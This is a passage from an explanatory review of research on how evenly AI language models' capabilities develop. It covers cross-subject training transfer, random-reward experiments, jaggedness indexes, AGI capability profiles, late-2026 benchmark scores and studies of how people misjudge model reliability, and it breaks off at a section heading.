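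If training mainly changes preferences, a gain in another subject may come from abilities that the model already had. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found good evidence of this in *Where and What to Reward?*, which used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They kept the training algorithm and the number of prompts (5,000) the same and changed only the subject and the reward. They trained one version on mathematics problems with checked answers, and another on ordinary conversation, with rewards from a second model that imitated human preferences and was never given the correct answers.

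| | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| After mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| After conversation | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Practising conversation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did, and both improved its programming by about 24 points. Conversation probably taught the model little mathematics, so both kinds of practice more likely made it better at using what it had already learned from text. Most of the gain in mathematics and programming came from the first 1,000 prompts, which also suggests that the model was drawing on existing knowledge. In mathematics, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, and formatting errors had been rare from the start, so better formatting does not explain the gain.

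Training can even raise scores when the rewards are random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other developers improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model from Meta could do so for 3.8%. Another possible reason is that the training algorithm strengthens habits the model already has, even when the rewards are random.

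The starting score can also be misleadingly low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards gave only marginal gains to a version of the same Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's score on the same 500 problems rose from 13% to 55% after supervised fine-tuning on a different kind of mathematics. Much of that gain came from learning to present its answers as the grader required. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%.

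Transfer experiments therefore need a comparison with training that could not have taught the skill. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), researchers trained a model on artificial logic problems with rewards for correct answers, and its scores on other benchmarks rose. They then tried the same amount of training with random rewards, with rewards only for the right format, and with correct proofs to imitate. None of these reproduced the gains, so the model apparently learned something from the logic problems that was useful elsewhere.

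### Does it depend on the training text?

If overlapping text explains the correlations, training on one subject should help mainly with subjects that the text covers well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this pattern. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on one of six subjects at a time, with 3,000 examples of each. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the model trained on a different subject. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables improved substantially only when the model trained on those tasks.

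They think the first three subjects benefited because the models had already seen so much material on them. That is plausible, but the second three also included some of the hardest tasks. Difficulty could explain part of the pattern, since even within mathematics and programming, the harder benchmarks gained less from practice on other subjects.

One of their tests was the zebra puzzle, in which clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house" determine who lives where. Their smaller model, trained on all six subjects, scored 39.4%. Three other models built from the same starting model, but trained mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less. The test gives partial credit, which even guesses should sometimes earn, so these three models may have scored this low because they gave their answers in the wrong form, rather than because almost nothing they had learned transferred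 to the puzzles.

Other experiments conflict on which subjects help each other. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made programming worse, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found for programming. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra by 21.8% even though the models remained poor at the games, which again suggests that practice brought out an existing ability. The starting model and the grading seem to matter so much that no single experiment can give a general rate of transfer between subjects.

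Overall, the experiments support partial transfer. That counts against the pure form of both of Epoch AI's worlds, but it does not show how the models acquired their shared abilities. Every experiment added a relatively short stage of training to models that had already learned from trillions of words, and any common ability could have formed during that earlier stage. Most also tested single replies. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) points out that earlier studies provide little evidence about tasks that take many steps, which Claude was unusually good at in Epoch AI's data.

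### A test with an unusual benchmark

Epoch AI proposes a more direct test, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure its questions have not leaked into the training text, and check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. The correlation should be strong in the deep world. In the contingent world, the models that do best on other benchmarks would have no particular advantage, because no developer would have worked on the skill.

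Nobody outside the companies knows what their models were trained on, so it is hard to tell which test questions differ from the training data. A puzzle that seems original to its inventor may resemble thousands of exercises that a developer bought. A strong correlation between benchmark scores would then look like evidence of general ability when it was the result of training on similar exercises. Researchers could avoid this problem by using models whose developers publish their training text, such as OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, but those models are weaker than the leading ones.

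The other obstacle is that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. Suppose researchers create 20 unusual benchmarks, and 15 follow the general factor while 5 do not. If all 5 exceptions become well known but only 3 of the other 15 do, most people will hear of 8 benchmarks, 5 of which seem to contradict the general factor, even though only a quarter of the original 20 do. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose the benchmarks before testing any models and publish every result.

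A weak correlation would also be ambiguous, because some models might only be unfamiliar with the type of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) partly addresses this by giving every model a little practice on a benchmark before comparing them. The models ranked quite differently on two sets of mathematics questions before practice, but the rankings agreed much more closely afterward. Some of the apparent differences in ability were therefore differences in preparation. This supports the idea that similar tasks share a common ability, but it doesn't show whether that ability extends to an unusual benchmark.

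The picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used come closer. Scores on these puzzles correlated weakly with scores on standard benchmarks, which fits the contingent view, but they tested only ten models.

### What would happen if investment slowed

All four explanations predict that scores will continue to rise together as long as developers keep spending more. Their predictions would differ if spending fell. Suppose a developer has been paying to improve 40 skills and can now afford to work on only 10. In the contingent world, the other 30 stop improving. In the deep world, work on the 10 raises the common ability, so all 40 continue to improve, though probably more slowly. With partial transfer, the other 30 improve to the extent that they share something useful with the 10.

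If computation and data are the main reason scores move together, progress would slow on nearly everything at about the same time. Ilić and Gignac found diminishing returns to the number of parameters, so each further gain from size would cost more. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would still allow some progress. If overlapping text is the main reason, progress would slow least on the skills people write about most, while rarer skills would improve only once someone paid for new data.

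Epoch AI's author doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from training models on practically every task. In the contingent world, where each improvement has a separate cost, broad progress lasts only as long as revenue and investment keep growing. Developers with less money would presumably keep the skills their own customers pay for, and new models' scores would become less correlated. A forecaster who assumed that neglected tasks would improve along with the average would then be much too optimistic about those tasks. The transfer experiments suggest that this mistake would be smaller for science or programming than for logic puzzles or following instructions.

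## How uneven are current models compared with people?

To measure how uneven a model is compared with people, researchers have to give both the same tasks and put the results on a common scale. Correlations between benchmarks do not provide this comparison.

Raw percentages don't show how uneven a model is compared with people. Suppose a model scores 80% on one test, where people average 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 40% on another, where people average 20% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The model is 2.5 standard deviations below the human average on the first test and 1 above it on the second, even though its raw score is higher on the first.

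### Scoring a model in human standard deviations

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring every task in this way:

*z* = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They then clip each *z* to the range −*C* to *C*, so that any value outside the range counts as the nearer limit. Their example sets *C* at 3, which only about one person in 700 would exceed if scores followed a normal distribution. Without a limit, a single ability such as multiplying long numbers would outweigh all the others, because a machine may be thousands of standard deviations above people at it.

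Their jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

*J* = √(average of (*z* − *z̄*)²)

where *z̄* is the model's average *z*. *J* is zero when a model is equally far from the human average at every task, and it can't exceed *C*. A low index doesn't mean that a model is as good as people, since one that was two standard deviations below them at everything would also score zero. People are uneven too, but measuring each task from the human average removes the usual human pattern.

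Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests, the AIME mathematics contest and ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must find a rule that changes one coloured grid into another.

| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% |
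| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99, and the puzzle score is (41 − 64.2) ÷ 22.8, or −1.02. With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the scores, so *J* is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scores 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles, so its *J* is 0.91. The newer model scores higher on both tasks, and by this measure it is also more even, because it improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

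Two tasks can only illustrate the method, and Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to later research. But even this small example shows how much the index depends on choices that have little to do with the model.

The human averages for AIME come from students who had already done well in an earlier contest, while those for the puzzles come from a general sample. If typical adults averaged 1 out of 15 on AIME with a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures), Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about 12 standard deviations above that average. Clipping would reduce that to 3, and *J* would be 2.01 instead of 1.50.

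The tests also have maximum scores. A perfect AIME score gives a *z* of only 2.50 and a perfect puzzle score gives 1.57, so any model with perfect scores on both has a *J* of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum in mathematics but far from it on the puzzles. Its successors' index was therefore almost certain to fall, regardless of any changes in abilities that the two tests don't cover.

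The index can make a specialised system look smooth. A chess program that scored +3 at chess and −3 at everything else would have a *J* of 1.80 on a list of 10 tasks. On a list of 100, its *J* would be only 0.60, lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, because the program would be equally bad at 99 of them. The program's average *z* on the longer list, −2.94, would show how weak it is overall, so the index is useful only alongside the average.

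Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, plan to report a profile instead of one number, comparing each system with the median and the 99th percentile of a human sample on each of their ten faculties. They warn that a model's results can vary widely when it repeats a task, so a single run could show a strength or weakness that the model doesn't have. The systems in their published profiles are hypothetical, and Google DeepMind launched a public contest in March 2026 to get the tests built.

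### GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published profile of real models. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis of human test scores.

Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities. In visual processing, for example, interpreting images and video is worth 4 points, generating them 3, visual reasoning 2, and searching a complicated picture 1. Evaluators award the points by using the best tests available at the time to judge whether a system can do the described tasks. A system gets full marks for doing as well as a highly proficient educated adult and nothing extra for doing better.

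| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, since neither could learn something in one conversation and reliably use it weeks later. Both also scored 0 out of 4 on avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

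Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses, and call workarounds that do this "capability contortions". For example, a developer can paste an entire project into a model's input so that the model seems to remember it, but this is expensive and fails for work that lasts weeks.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives some of the results behind the low visual scores. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than guessing. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, thinks ordinary engineering can close most of the gaps, but he expects memory storage to need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

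Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total depends on the weights. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together count for 30% of the total. If they counted for 50% and the other seven domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 68. The researchers recommend publishing the profile along with the total, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything new.

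The scores are also out of date. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, has a dashboard that tracks the industry's progress by this definition. But in August 2026 the definition's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Those scores show how the two models differed, but they are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

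### Does a human list of abilities suit a machine?

Psychologists derived these ten domains from studies of how people differ from one another. Someone with broad general knowledge must once have been able to store new memories, so only a person with severe amnesia could score 9 for knowledge and 0 for storage, as GPT-5 does. This combination is ordinary for a language model, because it acquires its knowledge during training and its network then stays fixed while people use it. The human categories still help identify an ability that users need and the model lacks, but they are less useful for predicting which abilities occur together.

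A model can also perform very differently on abilities that people group under one name. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on working memory, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 4 out of 10 for it. The most likely explanation is the form of the material, since GPT-5 got full marks for remembering text but 1 out of 4 for images and none for sound.

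The same work found verbal comprehension at or above the 98th percentile and perceptual reasoning below the 1st. Those percentiles are about 2.05 standard deviations above the human average and 2.33 below it. A profile with one score at each of these levels would have a jaggedness index of at least 2.19, compared with 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the two indexes are based on different tests, so these models may not have been more uneven than Gemini.

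In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises the more basic objection that tests for people rely on unstated assumptions, such as that nobody taking them has memorised large parts of the internet. Her objection is similar to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning about intelligence tests.

One response is to stop using human norms. *Uneven Evolution* finds that human tests are too easy for models in some areas and too hard in others, so it introduces tests whose difficulty goes far beyond human limits and scores models against other models. This gives finer distinctions between models but doesn't show how any of them compares with people. Morris and colleagues point out that lists of human abilities may also omit things only machines can do. For example, none of the ten domains gives credit for reading a million words in a few minutes and answering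 questions about all of them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine scales, each with five levels, and level 5 is equivalent to full human ability. Expert panels rated the AI of late 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory. They rated it at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, handling objects, and robotic intelligence.

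Much of this profile's apparent smoothness comes from the method. No two ratings are more than one level apart, but five levels are too few to show large differences. Each rating also covers a wide range of skills, so one superhuman skill hardly affects it. The ratings describe the state of the art across many systems, including robots, and no single machine had that profile.

### What the neuropsychological tests found

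Most benchmarks test skills that people learn at school or work. In 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine basic mental functions, and gave them to ten models that predate GPT-6. They also gave two of the tests to 11 people and text versions of the third to 9.

The third test was Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles. People got 81% right when the patterns were pictures (a figure from earlier research) but only about 43% when they were strings of characters. Models did better with characters than with pictures. GPT-5 outscored people on the character version, getting 54% right when choosing from eight answers and 60.5% when writing its own, although the picture and character versions were meant to test the same ability.

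In the search for hidden tokens, a player opens boxes one at a time and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. The score is

(tokens found ÷ tokens hidden) × (1 − avoidable mistakes ÷ guesses)

A player who finds 18 of 24 tokens and makes 15 avoidable mistakes in 60 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. People averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. Models always had access to their earlier moves, but GPT-5 scored only 0.63 when it saw the boxes as pictures. Adding a text description with no new information raised its score to 0.99.

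The models did best on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must work out an unstated rule for matching cards and notice when it changes. Several scored in the human range. Most of the weaker models' mistakes on the picture version came after they had found the right rule. They stopped following it, or went back to a rule that earlier feedback had ruled out.

Together, the results suggest that the models' unevenness on these tests came more from handling pictures than from reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott similarly found that models scored 15 to 40 points higher on visual puzzles when someone described the puzzles in text. The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to use a model, because a model that misreads a photograph will still give wrong answers about it, even if it reasons well about a description of the same scene.

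Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which parts of the tests were hard for people and which were hard for each model. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern correlated with the human one at 0.79 and GPT-5's at 0.72, while the correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative. Those two were among the strongest models in the group, so patterns of difficulty may become more like those of people as models improve, but the study included too few models and people to establish this.

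Even strong models were inconsistent between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easier picture version of the token search, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have given a score far from that average.

### The leading scores in late 2026

Newer models have done far better on some of the hardest tests. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, for the model the company began releasing in September 2026. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it came out in July 2025. Few mathematicians could solve more than a handful of its problems without help, because the problems come from many specialities.

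The same announcement gives 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, designed it to be easy for people and hard for machines. Its games come without instructions, so a player has to find out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the result depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games:

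| Harness | What the model can carry forward | Astra's best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, plus compressed versions of long conversations | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Both results are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than thinking time did. Astra scored above 96% at every thinking setting with the Provider Adapter, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness.

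ARC Prize also counted the actions Astra took when it used the Provider Adapter. Astra took fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among people who finished it, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. Leaving out those who gave up makes the baseline slightly harder to beat than the typical participant's performance. People could not write and run programs while they played, and in these runs neither could Astra.

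These scores aren't directly comparable in a profile. A score of 62.7% on the Standard harness is well short of what people can do, since people have solved every game, while even 20% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would be far beyond nearly everyone. Converting either result to human standard deviations would require the spread of human scores on the same test, and too few people could score above zero on Tier 4 for anyone to calculate that spread.

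Scoring rules also change what a percentage means, especially on tests of operating a computer, where one task can take many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The model scores 90% if the test gives credit for each step, but about 35% if it counts only tasks with every step right. Two equally capable models scored under different rules would therefore appear to differ in ability.

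METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people instead of using percentages. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, mostly on software tasks, and warned that its tests could not reliably measure longer horizons.

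Time horizons are easier to compare between kinds of work. When METR compared them in July 2025, leading models had horizons of roughly one to three hours on programming, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. This gap is much larger than most benchmark percentages suggest, although the models are now more than a year old.

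### Are the profiles getting smoother?

Models' weakness on ARC-AGI-3 is the best example of one that shrank quickly. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% on the Standard harness in September. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

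But closing one gap doesn't show that models' overall profiles are becoming more even. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and models can't, and it plans a new test now that models have caught up on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who follows only its tests will keep seeing dramatic weaknesses disappear and new ones take their place. ARC Prize also calls ARC-AGI-3 narrow in scope, with fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

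The few profiles that cover more than one generation of models show different trends. Gemini's index fell from 1.50 to 0.91, partly because the tests have maximum scores. Unevenness rose across the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*. With each domain's score expressed as a percentage of its 10 points, the standard deviation across domains was 27 percentage points for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-5. GPT-5 improved in seven domains but still scored zero on storing memories, which was now much further below its average. This comparison is also limited because GPT-4 already had the lowest possible score in four domains.

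Time horizons suggest a third answer. METR found in 2025 that horizons for operating a computer were growing at about the same rate as those for programming. If both double every four months, a 40-fold gap between them stays 40-fold, and the profile remains just as uneven. But the weaker skill reaches any given horizon about 21 months after the stronger one, or 27 months if the gap is 100-fold. The same trend could therefore be described as a persistent gap or as a delay of about two years.

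The order of strengths also seems fairly stable across systems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several systems and found profiles with similar shapes but different overall levels. Knowledge of facts, language and social understanding were among the strongest in most of them. Planning actions, working out how to use things to reach a goal, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest. A strong general factor would look like this if developers improved everything together without changing what models are relatively good at.

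Other weaknesses have also lasted. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* describes a 2026 model that led the rankings for programming and visual puzzles but still had trouble distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't, a weakness that had also lowered the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A profile that included housework would show a much greater weakness, since robots still do so little of it. Most of this evidence comes from models older than Astra, and results on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly in six months, so some of these weaknesses may already be smaller.

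*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reasonably describes the tasks on which models overtook human experts between 2023 and 2026 as bounded, well specified and checkable. It still calls the frontier jagged. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the models' weaknesses to thinking that people never record, much like the tacit knowledge that may protect experienced workers. Benchmarks also miss the abilities that depend on this thinking, so developers may not notice the gap. This explanation is plausible but hard to test until someone names the missing abilities in advance. Astra's success at games without instructions also shows that a model can acquire at least some skills of this kind.

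Whether capability profiles become smoother matters for how AI replaces people's work. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that very uneven models will mostly complement workers, who can fill the gaps, while smoother models might have little effect until they become cheaper than people, and then replace workers quickly. They also note that this unevenness may be temporary.

### When a small change breaks a skill

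Mitchell doubts an assumption behind all these profiles, that a score on a task describes a fairly stable skill. She argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but a model may solve a problem and then fail at one that looks almost the same to us.

Her main example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant facts to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five, and every model tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. A profile based on the original problems would have overstated the models' arithmetic reasoning.

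Khoja and Hiscott describe a similar failure with pictures. An engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and models' scores fell sharply, though people would hardly notice the change in size. Khoja and Hiscott take this as evidence of poor perception rather than poor reasoning. Mitchell would presumably count it as another sign that the models' abilities are unlike ours. Both interpretations could be right.

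Mitchell gives two reasons why a high score might fall after such changes. The model may have seen the questions before. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A model may also reach right answers for the wrong reasons, like a network that learned to identify skin cancer partly from the rulers that doctors had placed beside malignant growths in photographs.

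Her argument is strong against anyone who treats a benchmark score as proof of a general skill, but it describes the models of late 2026 less well, because the Apple experiments and the GPT-4 results involve much older ones. Memorisation is also a poor explanation of Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, since ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it used for that result. Practice on similar games could have helped, but Astra still had to work out the rules of each one.

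Irrelevant details and unfamiliar wording also mislead people, so the size of a model's drop in score means little by itself. If a change lowers a model's score from 95% to 75% and people's from 90% to 70%, it has made the problem harder for both. But if people stay at 90%, the model has a weakness that its original score didn't show. Researchers could find out how much of Mitchell's criticism still applies by giving the same altered problems to current models and to people, and reporting both drops.

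## How well can people or measured profiles predict success on an unseen task?

People who use a language model seldom have a tested profile of its capabilities. They try a few requests and use the results to decide what else to trust it with. Researchers have studied how accurate these judgments are and have built statistical methods that make similar predictions from a model's past results.

### How people revise their expectations

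Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The survey didn't name any model. They collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including school and university subjects, law and logic puzzles.

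For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. To find the pairs that did change people's estimates, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict them, and retrained it as more answers came in. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, the final version ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that considered only whether the first question was answered correctly. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways. They also react more to failure. BERT's average predicted chance of a changed estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

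An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, and continue to expect this after seeing evidence against it. This could still be consistent with how rarely people in the survey changed their estimates, because someone who already expects a model to be good at everything has little reason to change their mind after one more right answer.

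### When a better model does worse

Vafa and colleagues point out that a model's usefulness depends on both how many questions it can answer and which ones people give it. They imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus.

Suppose a user has 100 arithmetic questions, 50 single-variable calculus questions and 50 multivariable calculus questions. The user correctly concludes that the first model can do only arithmetic, gives it the 100 arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. The user sees the second model succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, wrongly concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all 200 questions. It answers 150 correctly, which is 50 more right answers than the first model gave, but also 50 more wrong ones.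 If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the user would have been better off with the first model, even though the second can do everything the first can.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. For each question, let *y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and let *b* be a person's estimate of the chance that it will. The score is

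*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

divided by the highest total possible. The number α is how much a mistake costs compared with the value of a right answer. Someone with a given α should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers tested eight models. Four of them are below, with the scores for different thresholds.

| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
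|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

The other four were two smaller versions of Llama-2, Mistral Instruct, and StripedHyena Nous. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes mattered little and worst of all eight models at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, because people see them succeed and then trust them with questions the models will get wrong. For example, Llama-2 worked out which position a football player ended up in after several swaps, then failed an almost identical question.

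The reasoning is sound, but the evidence that GPT-4 was worse is weak. GPT-4's score at the 99% threshold is only 0.013 below Alpaca's, and the researchers calculated each score from just 500 pairs of questions. They also used BERT's predictions of what people would believe, rather than asking people about each model. All eight models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with the leading models of 2026.

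The low scores for every model are more informative. A person who answered 50% to every question would score 0.5 in every column. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. A score near 0.38 means that people were, on average, a little over 60% confident that the model would answer those questions correctly.

### Projecting human difficulty onto machines

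In *Human Learning about AI*, first circulated in 2024, the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux suggest that people make such mistakes because they judge an AI by how hard a task is for humans. People then take failure at an easy task as a sign of low ability, and success at a hard one as a sign that the AI will succeed at everything easier. In their laboratory experiments, participants expected an AI to do worse on mathematics questions that humans find harder, but its success on those questions was unrelated to human difficulty.

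Someone who judges an AI as they would a student can give up on it too soon after one failure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a strong student fails an easy question 2% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. If a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, one failure raises the chance that the student is weak from 50% to 95%. Now suppose a strong AI fails 20% of questions and a weak one fails 40%, regardless of difficulty. One failure on an easy question then raises the chance that the AI is weak from 50% to only 67%.

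Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Unhelpful answers reduced potential users' trust and later use of the AI more when they were further from what a person might have said, even though these answers were no more informative about the quality of its advice than other unhelpful answers.

Whether it is a mistake to project human ideas of difficulty onto a model depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Haznitrama and colleagues found humanlike patterns of difficulty in only two of the ten models they tested. A user's intuitions could therefore work well for one model and badly for another, and the user couldn't tell from an ordinary conversation which kind they were using.

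### When passing a human test is not enough

Tests made for people rely on a similar assumption. Marina Mancoridis, Vafa and two colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that such a test is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

They reason that an exam can be short because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Suppose everyone who misunderstands a concept makes one of three mistakes, and an exam has one question to catch each mistake. A person who passes must understand the concept. But a model might have a fourth misunderstanding that no person has, and pass because no question tests for it. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

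One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they then judged whether something was an example of a concept they had just defined, they made just over half as many errors as they would have by guessing. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

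The argument about validity is convincing, but the experiment needs a comparison with people, since plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it. If people who define a concept correctly also misapply it 20% of the time, only the models' failures beyond that rate would be unlike human ones. The models were also older than those now in use. Even so, a correct definition was clearly a poor basis for predicting whether these models could apply a concept.

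### The experiment with consultants

Misjudging a model also causes problems at work. In an experiment published in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe for a neglected market, including suggesting ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. The researchers had chosen tasks that GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks on average, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

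The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, by including details in the interviews that changed the meaning of the spreadsheet's figures. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. Graders thought the consultants who used GPT-4 argued better for their recommendations, even when the recommendations were wrong.

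This experiment shows that skilled professionals, working in their own field, often failed to notice when GPT-4 was leading them to a wrong answer. The training apparently didn't help them notice, and may have made them more trusting. The experiment doesn't measure how often people misjudge a model in ordinary work, because the researchers picked both projects to show a contrast and decided who would have GPT-4.

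### Rating questions and models on the same scales

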